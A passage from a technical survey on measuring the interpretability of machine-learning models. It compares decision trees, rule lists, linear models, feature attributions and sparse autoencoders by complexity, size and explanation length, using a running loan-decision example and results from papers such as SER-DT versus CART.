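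This definition lets us measure the number of features in an explanation, but an explanation can be long even when every feature in it is needed. If all 20 conditions of the medical rule are necessary, the sufficient reason for a patient who meets them contains all 20. Suppose the linear model has 1,000 yes/no features with equal weights and answers yes when at least 500 are present. For a case with all 1,000 present, every sufficient reason contains 500 features. The formula in v17 and v4 does very well, with at most two features per explanation, because the definition ignores what the features mean.

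### Computational ease

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, leave people out of the definition and ask how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's predictions. Let $Q(C)$ be the problem of answering question $Q$ for models of class $C$. Then $C_1$ is strictly more interpretable than $C_2$ with respect to $Q$ if there are complexity classes $K_1$ and $K_2$ such that

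$$Q(C_1) \in K_1, \qquad Q(C_2) \text{ is hard for } K_2, \qquad K_1 \subsetneq K_2$$

Informally, the question is easier for the first class of models than for the second. The comparisons rely on standard conjectures, such as P ≠ NP. For models with yes/no features, Barceló and colleagues give these results:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features reverse the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
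| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Do these particular feature values fix the prediction? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many of the possible cases get a positive prediction? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. No known method is that fast for the other entries. Researchers believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems are harder still.

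A small linear model shows where the differences come from. Suppose four yes/no features carry 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, a loan needs 6 points, and an applicant has all four features. Adding features in order of weight, starting with the heaviest, gives the smallest sufficient reason. The first feature gives only 4 points, but the first two give 7, which is enough without the others. The same ordering answers the first question in the table. Losing the heaviest feature leaves 6 points, so the applicant still gets the loan, but losing the two heaviest leaves 3, so the applicant is refused. Counting how many of the 16 possible applicants get the loan (seven do) is harder because it means considering combinations of features, and 1,000 features have $2^{1000}$ combinations. Barceló and colleagues show that the count becomes easy again if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the points score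 that Rudin describes, and that a program can approximate it efficiently in any case.

For a tree, counting is simple. If there are 10 features and a path tests three of them, its leaf covers $2^7$, or 128, cases, and a program only has to add up the counts for the leaves. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is a difficult covering problem, because it means choosing the fewest features that together rule out every leaf of the opposite class. A program can still quickly find a sufficient reason that may not be the smallest by starting with all the features and dropping each one that the prediction doesn't need.

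These results agree with the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, except that linear models and networks tie on counting. They don't rank trees against linear models. A finer analysis separates shallow networks from deep ones on the first question, but only when the depths are far apart, such as 6 layers and 36. This result also depends on a further conjecture and a limit on the number of digits in the weights.

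Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, ask which quantities make such problems hard. A problem may be manageable when some parameter $k$ is small, ideally because the running time is $f(k) \cdot n^c$, where $n$ is the size of the input and the exponent $c$ doesn't depend on $k$. They show that such a running time is unlikely for finding the smallest sufficient reason in a tree, where $k$ is the number of features in the reason. A program can try every set of $k$ features, but with 100 features to choose from, there are 161,700 sets of 3 and about 17 trillion sets of 10.

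Finding a sufficient reason of any size takes polynomial time for a decision tree, but for a decision set or list it is hard even when every rule is short, though it becomes manageable when there are few rules. Readers did well with decision sets in the experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, so a format can suit people and still be hard for a program to explain. Ordyniak and colleagues conclude that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since models differ in which explanations they support and how much computation those explanations take. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends this work to models that combine many others.

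Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability. They note that their analysis covers the worst case and that the ranking depends on the questions chosen. Their definition also compares classes of models, so it cannot distinguish the 5,000-node tree from loan tree B.

### The definitions compared

The table applies the definitions to the four examples. It leaves out algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, which depends on how the model was trained.

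| Definition | Tree of 5,000 nodes | Linear model with 1,000 weights | Formula in v17 and v4 | Medical rule with 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable terms | Needs a test | Needs a test | No | Probably, for a doctor |
| Simulatability | One path yes, whole tree no | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposability | Yes | Yes, if the features are familiar | No | Yes |
| Meaning assigned by the reader | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Only if the reader knows the variables | Yes, for a doctor |
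| Succinct explanations | Depends on the paths | Depends on the weights | Yes | Not if every condition is needed |
| Computational ease | Easy on three of four questions | Easy on three of four questions | Easy | Easy |

The definitions differ most on the formula, which meets all those based on quantity or calculation but fails those that require the reader to know what the variables mean. The medical rule may fail only succinctness. A measure that counts conditions would rank the formula above the rule, though a doctor would almost certainly prefer the rule.

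An explanation of the linear model can be easy to compute but hard to read. When the weights are equal, a program finds the smallest sufficient reason almost immediately, but the person who asked for it has to read 500 features.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways to evaluate interpretability, which differ in how closely they resemble actual use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing their real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether they do better, for example by catching more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the results with those from explanations written by people. These studies give the strongest evidence, but they are expensive and take up experts' time.

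Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they receive an explanation and an input and have to work out the model's output. For example, a participant given loan tree A might have to work out the decision for an applicant with an income of 20, no past default and debts of 15. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output, here a refusal, and have to say what would change it. A person could do well on forward simulation, which requires following one path through the tree, but badly on counterfactual simulation, which requires searching the tree.

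Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for human understanding, such as the number of nodes or non-zero weights. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models or the proxy. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments with people would be unethical. A researcher who presents a sparser model as more interpretable assumes that someone has already shown that sparsity helps people.

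Validation also has to fit the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and people's performance in the cells. One cell might record how well a tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Statistical analysis of the table could reveal which properties of an explanation matter for which tasks. Filling the table would take many studies, because each cell needs its own. They also doubt that the sizes of explanations can be compared by counting different kinds of units, because a prototype can contain much more information than a single feature.

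Tree B makes the same decisions as tree A with fewer nodes, so it is more interpretable by node count. A researcher could test that ranking by giving each tree to a different group of loan officers, asking both groups about the same applicants, and checking whether the group with tree B was faster or made fewer mistakes. A positive result would justify using node counts to compare small trees for that task. It would not show that node counts predict how well people find counterfactuals, or that they work for trees with thousands of nodes.

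Even a validated proxy can fail once an algorithm optimises it. An algorithm that minimises the number of conditions could combine income, debt and past default into one invented variable and test only that. The model would then have a single condition, but an applicant who read it would learn almost nothing about why the bank refused the loan.

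## Counting the size of a model

A researcher has to decide what a part is before counting the parts of a model. *Interpretability With Accurate Small Models* notes that there is no standard notion of size across model families, or even within one. One person may measure a decision tree by its depth and another by its number of leaves, and two people who both use depth may disagree about whether a tree of depth 10 is still interpretable. The loan models are small enough to measure in all the common units.

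### Trees

The usual measures of a decision tree's size are the number of nodes, the number of leaves and the depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path. Loan tree A has 13 nodes (6 tests and 7 leaves) and a depth of 4. Tree B has 7 nodes (3 tests and 4 leaves) and a depth of 3.

*Greedy Algorithm for Deriving Decision Rules from Decision Tree Ensembles* notes that a tree has one more leaf than it has tests if every test has two possible answers. Counting tests, leaves or nodes therefore ranks such trees in the same order. The rankings can differ when tests can have more than two answers, since a single test on a feature with 20 values can produce 20 leaves.

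A tree's depth is the largest number of tests any applicant can face. It doesn't show how many applicants follow the longest path or how many tests the tree contains in total, which can range from 4 to 15 for a tree of depth 4.

None of these counts depends on what a test contains. A TREPAN node that combines several conditions counts as one node, and so does a test of whether 0.3 × age + 0.7 × blood pressure exceeds a threshold, an example from the 2025 paper by Guidotti and colleagues. The counts also don't adjust for repetition. Tree A tests debt in two places, and a reader who understands one of those tests has little to learn from the other.

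### Rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues define the size of a decision set as its number of rules, and the length of a rule as its number of conditions. They also measure overlap. If cover($r$) is the set of cases in the data that meet the conditions of rule $r$, then

$$\text{overlap}(r, r') = \text{cover}(r) \cap \text{cover}(r')$$

They look for sets with little overlap, because any case that two rules cover goes to the tie-break. The loan function fits in an unordered set of two rules and three conditions:

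```
if past default, refuse
if income is below 50 and debt is above 10, refuse
default: grant
```

The two rules overlap on applicants with a past default, a low income and high debts. The definition counts this overlap even though it is harmless, since both rules refuse these applicants. *No silver bullet* uses "overlap" only for rules that predict different classes. It also notes that Lakkaraju's definition covers only cases in the dataset, so two conflicting rules can have zero overlap and still both apply to a new applicant.

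The paths through a tree never overlap, but *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) points out that together they must cover every case. A rule set can leave some cases to the default, which makes it shorter. Under the set above, everyone who gets a loan gets it by default, so no rule explains why. Neither the number of rules nor the number of conditions reflects this missing explanation.

Tree A can be written as 7 rules, one per path, with 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 4 conditions, or 21 in total. Tree B can be written as 4 rules with 1, 2, 3 and 3 conditions, or 9 in total. These totals also depend on how repeated tests are counted. Some of tree A's paths test income twice, and if all the tests of one feature on a path count as a single condition, its total falls from 21 to 18.

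Counting only the printed conditions in an ordered rule list underestimates its size, because each rule applies only if the earlier rules have failed. In a medical example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the third rule predicts diabetes from two conditions, body mass index and age, but the two rules before it contain four more. The loan rule list has 3 conditions as printed. If each rule had to stand alone, the rules would need 1, 2 and 3 conditions and the closing "else" would need 3, for a total of 9, the same as for tree B.

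### Linear models and regions

The usual measure of a linear model's size is the number of non-zero weights. The loan function can also be written as a linear model, in which a past default adds 2 points, an income below 50 adds 1, and debts above 10 add 1. Applicants with 2 points or more are refused. This model has three non-zero weights.

LIME's cap of $K$ features limits the same count. Ribeiro and colleagues kept $K$ constant and set it to 10 in their simulated experiments, although they suggest that it could be as large as the user can handle. They also expect the right form of explanation to depend on the audience. Machine learning practitioners might follow a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables depend on one another), while lay people might prefer a few weighted features. Their general formula doesn't specify how to compare a tree's depth with a linear model's number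 of non-zero weights, so it can't determine whether a tree of depth 3 is simpler than a linear model with five weights. In practice, LIME avoids this problem by using only linear models.

A count of non-zero weights treats a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 1,000, so Guidotti and colleagues (2025) also allow a measure of the weights' magnitude. (Their printed formula for the count would give the number of zero weights, but their text makes clear that they mean non-zero weights.) Magnitude depends on scale. The weights in the loan example add up to 4, and doubling every weight and the threshold would raise the sum to 8 without changing any decision.

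Some researchers count regions, the parts into which a model divides the input space. Each leaf of a tree is a region, so tree A has 7 and tree B has 4. But if a region can have any shape, the loan function has only two, one for applicants who get loans and one for those who don't.

### One function, several sizes

| Measure | Tree A | Tree B | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or conditions as printed | 6 | 3 | 3 |
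| Leaves, or rules including the default | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Depth | 4 | 3 | – |
| Conditions with every rule written out in full | 21 | 9 | 9 |

All three models make the same decision for every applicant, so these numbers measure how someone wrote the function down rather than the function itself. A model may be large because its function is complicated or because someone wrote a simple function badly.

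One remedy is to measure a function by the size of the smallest tree that computes it. For the loan function, that is tree B, because all three features affect some decisions and a tree has to test each of them at least once. For larger functions, finding the smallest tree is a hard search problem. The measure would also apply only to trees, since a function that needs a huge tree may be short when written as a linear model.

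In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues treat size as only a rough approximation of complexity. They argue that the total number of conditions is a poor measure for an ordered list of rules, because different cases require checking different numbers of rules. (The sentence introducing this objection calls the total "a suitable way" to measure complexity, but the argument makes sense only with a "not".) They consider the average number of conditions checked per case a fairer measure, although it measures the size of explanations rather than the size of the model.

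In *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?*, a 2024 comparison on ten datasets, a method that produces ordered lists of rules had the fewest rules on many of the datasets. But it scored as more complex than other methods when the count for each prediction included the conditions of earlier rules.

Guidotti and colleagues also compare trees with rules in their survey. A tree-growing algorithm usually chooses a feature and adds a branch for each possible answer, including answers that turn out not to matter, while a rule-learning algorithm adds one condition at a time and can leave those answers out. They add that an optimal rule set names each class only once, but this is true only if a rule may contain "or", which would let the two refusal rules above merge into one. They conclude that judging whether a tree or an equivalent set of rules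 is more complex can be very subjective.

### Feature attributions

Attributions need other measures, because a method may give every feature a number even when most of the numbers are tiny. Suppose an applicant scores 100 points above the average, and two explainers divide those points among five features:

| Feature | Explainer 1 | Explainer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 82 | 50 |
| Debt | 5 | 50 |
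| Past default | 5 | 0 |
| Years at address | 4 | 0 |
| Number of accounts | 4 | 0 |

The simplest measure is the number of features above a threshold. With a threshold of 0, explainer 1 has five features and explainer 2 has two. With a threshold of 10, explainer 1 has one and explainer 2 still has two, so the ranking reverses.

Two other measures need no threshold. The Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, shows how concentrated the attributions are. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) computes it by ignoring the signs of the attributions and sorting them from smallest to largest. If $|\phi|_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of $d$ values, then

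$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\sum_i |\phi_i|} \cdot \frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

The index is 0 when all features have equal attributions and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has all the attribution. With five features, the last fraction is 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in turn. For explainer 1, the sum is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.186, so $G$ is about 0.63. For explainer 2, the sum is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, so $G$ is 0.60.

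Entropy measures how evenly the attributions are spread. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total, again ignoring signs, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Lower entropy means a more concentrated explanation. The entropy is 1.04 bits for explainer 1 and exactly 1 bit for explainer 2, so explainer 2 is more concentrated by entropy, while explainer 1 is more concentrated by the Gini index. The differences are small, but they show that the ranking still depends on the choice of measure even without a threshold.

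The Gini index also depends on features that aren't used in the explanation. If the bank's data had 95 more features, all with an attribution of 0, explainer 2's index would rise from 0.60 to 0.98, although the reader would still see two features with 50 points each. The explanation's entropy would stay at 1 bit. Similarly, images of handwritten digits are mostly black pixels, so even an ordinary model can have a high index. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore compares training methods by how far each raises the index above that of an ordinary model on the same data.

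### Size across all types of explanation

The review of metrics by Dembinsky and colleagues has an online version, hosted by the German research centre DFKI, which gathers the measures of explanation size under one heading:

| Explanation | Units |
|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | Depth, nodes or leaves |
| Surrogate rules | Rules, or conditions per rule |
| Feature attribution | Features above a threshold, entropy or Gini index |
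| Concepts | Concepts above a threshold |
| Examples | Number of examples |
| Text | Words or sentences |
| Any type | File size in bytes |

Measuring a whole rule set also requires choosing between the average, sum and maximum of its rule lengths. For example, a set with rules of 1, 1 and 7 conditions has a lower average than a set with two rules of 4 conditions each (3 against 4), but a higher sum (9 against 8) and a higher maximum (7 against 4).

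For attributions, the DFKI catalogue includes a method that combines the counts at many thresholds to avoid relying on a single one. The result still depends on whether the attributions are rescaled first. If the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 100, the average count for both explainers above is exactly one feature, because the area under the curve of counts equals the 100 points each explainer divides among the features. If each explainer's numbers are first rescaled so that the largest is 1, and the thresholds run from 0 to 1, the averages are 1.2 and 2.

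### Bytes and bits

File size is the only unit in the table that applies to every type of explanation. Both a heatmap and a rule list, for example, can be measured in bytes. The catalogue's rationale for using file size is that sparse explanations compress better. But file size depends heavily on the format. As plain text in UTF-8, the loan rule list takes 103 bytes and the drawing of tree B takes 191, of which 84 are indentation and branch lines. Compression would shrink both files by amounts that depend on the compression program.

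Description length uses an explicit code instead of a file, and counts the bits needed to send an explanation to someone who knows the code. Suppose the code for a tree uses 1 bit per node to distinguish tests from leaves, 1 bit per leaf for the class, and 2 bits per test to pick one of the four tests that appear in the loan trees. Tree A then takes 13 + 7 + 12 = 32 bits, and tree B takes 7 + 4 + 6 = 17. A similar code for rule lists takes 20 bits for the loan list if it allows several conditions per rule, and 17 if it allows only one. The list is therefore longer than tree B or the same length, depending on which other lists the code must be able to express.

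*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies description length to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to study the inside of neural networks. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations, the numbers its units produce for an input, into features from a large dictionary. These features are patterns in the activations, not properties of a case such as income. Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers commonly treat having fewer active features as more interpretable.

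If $L_0$ features are active out of $D$, and each active value takes $B$ bits, the description length is at most roughly

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify which feature is active. A larger dictionary can reduce the number of active features, but identifying each one takes more bits. For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, an early language model, $L_0$ is 65, $D$ is 25,000 and $B$ is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending all 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits.

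At the opposite extreme, every possible text of 128 tokens has its own dictionary entry, so only one feature is active for each text. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives about 2,006, made up of 7 bits for the value and 1,999 to identify the entry. They appear to have multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, the autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin.

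The ranking also depends on the precision of the numbers. With 32 bits per value, the autoencoder would need about 3,030 bits and the one-feature extreme only 2,031. Ayonrinde and colleagues reduce the precision until the error in reconstructing the activations exceeds a set tolerance, so the result depends on that tolerance. They also leave the bits needed to send the dictionary out of their formula because that number doesn't grow with the amount of data, but the dictionary for the one-feature extreme would be impossibly large.

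Description length corrects a fault in counting active features. Suppose two features are each active half the time, independently. On average one feature is active, and the description takes 2 bits. An autoencoder could instead use three features: one for when only the first is active, one for when only the second is active, and one for when both are. Each would be active a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.75 active features, so this version looks simpler by that count. But its description takes 2.43 bits, and the reader has to learn a third feature that adds nothing new.

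Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that had equal reconstruction error on handwritten digits. The features resembled pen strokes in the autoencoder with the shortest description, small fragments in those with more active features, and almost whole digits in those with fewer.

A short code can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that description length doesn't measure: people must be able to understand each feature separately, and the explanation of several features must be the sum of the explanations of each.

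### Measures of behaviour

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, ignore how a model is written and measure only how its output responds to its inputs. They split a model's output into an average, an effect for each feature on its own, and a remainder:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \text{interactions}$$

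To find the main effect $f_j$, they use the cases in each small interval of the feature to estimate how the prediction changes over that interval, and add up the changes. They then compute three measures.

**Features used.** A program draws sample cases, changes one feature at a time and counts the feature if any prediction changes. The count can be wrong if the sample is too small. On trees trained to predict house prices, it was off by 0.28 features on average with 10 sampled cases and exactly right with 500.

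**Interaction strength.** This is the share of the variation in the model's output that the main effects fail to reproduce:

$$\text{IAS} = \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - f_0 - \sum_j f_j(x_{ij})\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - f_0\big)^2}$$

**Main effect complexity** is the average number of parameters needed to approximate each feature's main effect with straight line segments. Features whose effects vary more get more weight in the average. Each approximation has to reproduce 95% of the effect's variation. Molnar and colleagues chose that threshold because the resulting approximations looked right to them, and they found anything from 90% to 99% reasonable.

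Loan trees A and B and the rule list get the same result on all three measures, because they are the same function. All use three features. Suppose that half of applicants have a past default, half have incomes below 50 and half have debts above 10, independently of one another. If a grant is 1 and a refusal is 0, the interaction strength is 0.27. The main effect complexity is 1, since each feature's effect is a single step, which the method scores the same as a straight line. (Interaction is different from correlation, although Islam and colleagues equate the two when they describe this work. The features in this calculation are uncorrelated but still interact.)

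These measures can compare a tree with a neural network and require only query access to the model. But they depend on the data as well as the model. If no applicant had a past default, the loan function's interaction strength would be 0.33. The measures also make some short trees look complex, as Molnar and colleagues acknowledge. On a superconductor dataset, a tree of depth 2 that used three features had an interaction strength of 0.22, nearly as high as the 0.25 for a random forest (a tree ensemble) that used 81. On another dataset, a tree of depth 2 that used only one feature had a main effect complexity of 3.0, compared with 1.0 for a linear model that used all eight features.

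Molnar and colleagues designed the measures to assess when plots and other after-the-fact explanations summarise a model well, a narrower purpose than ranking models by readability. The average in a partial dependence plot becomes less representative of individual cases as interactions grow stronger. A high score is therefore a reason not to rely on such a plot, even if the model is a small tree that is easy to read directly.

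Later work keeps this approach but varies the measures. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) repeats Molnar's definitions but describes the number of features alone as often a suitable proxy for complexity. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures the share of features used, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect changes direction. All three pairs of features in the loan function interact, so it gets the worst possible score for interactions, even though they account for only 27% of the variation in the example above. It gets the best possible score for direction because a higher income never counts against an applicant and a larger debt never helps.

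## Explanation size: counting what one prediction needs

An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan needs to see only the tests applied to them. Loan tree A contains six tests, but no applicant goes through more than four, and one with a past default goes through only two. Even in the balanced tree of 5,000 nodes, each applicant goes through only 11 or 12. A tree with fewer tests can also need longer explanations. A single chain of ten tests is smaller than a balanced tree of 15, but some applicants have to go through all ten, while no one goes through more than four in the balanced tree.

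Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT*, used "explanation size" to mean the amount of information needed to explain a model's decision in one customer's case. Their definition covers rule lists and rule sets. They believed that shrinking a model would generally shrink its explanations, but warned that this might not always happen. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, used the same name for a different measure, for decision trees.

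### Distinct features on a path

For Souza and colleagues, the explanation size of a leaf $\ell$, written $\text{expl}(\ell)$, is the number of different features in the tests on the path from the root to that leaf. The depth of the leaf is the number of tests, including repeats. A whole tree $T$ then has a worst-case and an average explanation size:

$$\text{expl}_{wc}(T) = \max_{\ell}\ \text{expl}(\ell) \qquad\qquad \text{expl}_{avg}(T) = \sum_{\ell} w(\ell)\,\text{expl}(\ell)$$

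Here $w(\ell)$ is the total weight of the cases that reach the leaf. With equal weights that add up to 1, the second formula is an ordinary average over cases. A bank could give refused applicants more weight, since they are most likely to ask for a reason.

The applicant with an income of 40, no past default and debts of 5 passes through four tests in tree A. Two of them concern income, so the explanation size is 3. In tree B the same applicant has three tests and three features. The worst-case explanation size is 3 for both trees, so only the average can separate them. Suppose the bank's applicants fall into these groups:

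| Applicants | Share | Tests in tree A | Features in tree A | Tests and features in tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | 20% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| No default, income 50 or more | 40% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| No default, income from 30 up to 50 | 20% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| No default, income below 30 | 20% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Tree B is better on average, but by much less in features than in tests.

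A larger tree can have shorter explanations than a smaller one that makes the same decisions. Suppose a third loan tree first checks whether income is below 50. If income is 50 or more, it checks for a past default. If income is below 50, it checks whether debt is above 10, refuses if it is, and checks for a past default if it isn't. This tree has nine nodes, and tree B has seven. But it refuses applicants with low incomes and high debts after checking two features, while tree B needs three for those with no past default. If 70% of applicants have low incomes, high debts and no past default, the nine-node tree checks an average of at most 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 features per applicant. Tree B checks an average of at least 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4.

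Souza and colleagues compare two trees of the same size and similar accuracy on Sensorless, a dataset for diagnosing electric drives. In each tree, the leaf with the most training cases covers about 11,500, and both leaves predict the same class. In one tree, the rule for that leaf requires D11 to be between −0.11 and 0.07, D9 to be above −0.01 and D10 to be at most 0.03. In the other, it requires only that D11 be between −0.01 and 0.03. The second rule is shorter, though the count doesn't measure whether the reader knows what D11 is.

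### Short explanations and shallow trees

A tree that uses few features on each path may have to test them many times, which makes it deep. Suppose a bank has eight past applicants, numbered 1 to 8, and granted loans to those with odd numbers. Each applicant also answered two yes/no questions, and the two answers differ for the odd-numbered applicants and match for the even-numbered ones. A tree that uses both answers has a depth of 2 and an explanation size of 2. A tree that uses only the application number has an explanation size of 1, but it needs a leaf for each applicant and so a depth of 3. No tree has both a depth of 2 and an explanation size of 1.

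This example also shows that a useless explanation can score well on the measure. In the tree with the smallest possible explanation size, the explanation for applicant 5 is that the bank granted the loan because the application number is 5.

Souza and colleagues prove that the conflict between the two goals has a limit. Let $n$ be the number of cases, and let a star mark the smallest value that any tree can achieve while classifying all $n$ cases correctly. Then there is a tree $T$ with

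$$\text{expl}_{wc}(T) = \text{expl}^*_{wc} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{depth}_{wc}(T) \le 2\,\text{depth}^*_{wc} + \log_2 n$$

The same holds for the averages when the weights add up to 1, though possibly with a different tree.

The proof uses trees whose tests have one branch for every value of a feature, instead of one branch on each side of a threshold. Such a tree never has to test a feature twice on the same path, because the first test reveals the exact value. Its depth can therefore equal its explanation size. Souza and colleagues show that the smallest possible depth of a many-branched tree equals the smallest possible explanation size of an ordinary tree. They convert an ordinary tree to a many-branched one by giving every test a branch for each value and deleting repeated tests. They convert it back by replacing each many-branched test with a series of threshold tests on the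 same feature, which lengthens the path but adds no new feature to it.

A careless replacement could make the tree very deep. Souza and colleagues prevent this with a result from coding theory that lets them give the shortest routes to the branches that most cases take. If $N$ cases reach a many-branched test and $m$ of them take a particular branch, then $\lceil \log_2 (N/m) \rceil + 1$ threshold tests are enough to reach that branch. For example, a case might be one of 1,024 at the root, one of 256 after the first feature, one of 8 after the second, and alone after the third. It then needs 3, 6 and 4 threshold tests, or 13 in total. A search that halved the list of values each time might need 10, 8 and 3, or 21 in total. Along any path the logarithms add up to at most $\log_2 n$, and the rounding and the extra test add at most two tests per feature. Since a path never has more features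 than tests, this gives the bound.

The bound is loose. With 1,024 cases and a shallowest tree of depth 3, it allows a depth of 16. The proof starts from the best many-branched tree, which no known method can find quickly. Starting from an approximately best one instead lets a computer build the final tree in polynomial time, but with an extra factor of order $\log n$ in both measures.

A second theorem shows that some conflict is unavoidable. Take $n$ cases in $c$ classes and a number $\alpha$ within a certain range. There is a dataset on which every tree has at least one of two faults: it is more than $\alpha/2$ times as deep as the shallowest tree, or its worst-case explanation size is more than

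$$\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\log_2\frac{n}{c}$$

times the smallest possible. The dataset resembles the eight applicants. One feature numbers the cases, and the classes follow one another in a repeating cycle along it, so a tree can classify everything with that feature alone if it is deep enough. Many yes/no features each separate off some of the cases. They allow a shallower tree, but only one that uses many of them on the same path.

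At realistic sizes, the theorem rules out little. With 4 classes, about 4 million cases ($2^{22}$) and $\alpha = 4$, it implies that a tree at most twice as deep as necessary must use at least two features on some path, where one would be enough. Even that assumes 4 million is large enough, since the theorem holds only once $n$ exceeds an unspecified multiple of $c$.

### How SER-DT builds a tree

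The construction in the proof uses unnecessary tests, so Souza and colleagues designed a more practical algorithm, SER-DT (for "short explainable rules"). It measures the work remaining at a node as $P(S) \cdot w(S)$, where $S$ is the set of cases at the node, $P(S)$ is the number of pairs of cases in $S$ with different classes, and $w(S)$ is the total weight of $S$. It counts these pairs because two cases with different classes cannot share a leaf without an error.

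Suppose six of ten borrowers should get loans and four shouldn't, and each borrower has a weight of 1. There are 6 × 4 = 24 mixed pairs and the total weight is 10, so the remaining work is 24 × 10 = 240. A test might send five good borrowers and one bad one to the left, and one good borrower and three bad ones to the right. The left side then has 5 mixed pairs and a weight of 6, which leaves 5 × 6 = 30 units of work. The right side has 3 mixed pairs and a weight of 4, which leaves 3 × 4 = 12.

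At each node, SER-DT proceeds as follows:

1. If all the cases have the same class, make a leaf.
2. Otherwise, look for a test that leaves each side with at most half of the remaining work. If there is one, use it and repeat the procedure on both sides.
3. If there is none, consider each feature in turn and find the single value whose cases hold the most remaining work. Choose the feature for which this largest amount is smallest.
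4. On that feature, find the lowest value $t$ at which the cases at or below $t$ hold at least half of the work. Use two tests to separate the cases below $t$, at $t$ and above $t$, and repeat the procedure on all three groups.

The test on the ten borrowers qualifies in step 2 because 30 and 12 are both below 120. Steps 3 and 4 deal with lopsided data. If most applicants at a node have missed exactly one payment, there may be no single threshold on missed payments that splits the node well. Two tests can isolate the applicants with one missed payment. Because both tests use the same feature, they add two to the depth but only one to the explanation size.

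Souza and colleagues prove that SER-DT comes within an $O(\log n)$ factor of the best possible tree on worst-case depth, average depth, worst-case explanation size and average explanation size. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Step 2 often leaves a choice between several tests, and here the algorithm can favour short explanations. CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, picks the test with the lowest Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes remain. If $|S_i|$ of the $|S|$ cases in a group belong to class $i$, then

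$$\text{Gini}(S) = 1 - \sum_i \left(\frac{|S_i|}{|S|}\right)^2$$

A test's impurity is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by how many cases each receives. For the ten borrowers, the impurity is 0.48 before the test and 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.375, or about 0.32, after it. SER-DT multiplies a test's impurity by a factor between 0 and 1 if the path has already used the feature. With a factor of 0.97, a test on a reused feature with an impurity of 0.320 counts as 0.310, so SER-DT chooses it over a test on a new feature with an impurity of 0.315. At this factor, SER-DT can choose a reused feature even if its test's impurity is up to about 3% higher.

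### SER-DT against CART

Souza and colleagues compared SER-DT with CART on 20 classification datasets, using ten random splits of each into 70% for training and 30% for testing. Both algorithms stopped at a depth of 6 and merged neighbouring leaves that predicted the same class. The factor was 0.97. Because of the depth limit, the trees made errors even on their training data, so the guarantees, which assume perfect classification, don't apply directly.

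| Dataset | Accuracy, SER-DT | Accuracy, CART | Average explanation size, SER-DT | Average explanation size, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 82.0% | 81.9% | 1.45 | 4.29 |
| Sensorless | 87.4% | 80.1% | 2.94 | 4.03 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 96.6% | 96.9% | 2.56 | 4.63 |
| Letter recognition | 44.9% | 47.9% | 3.34 | 5.50 |
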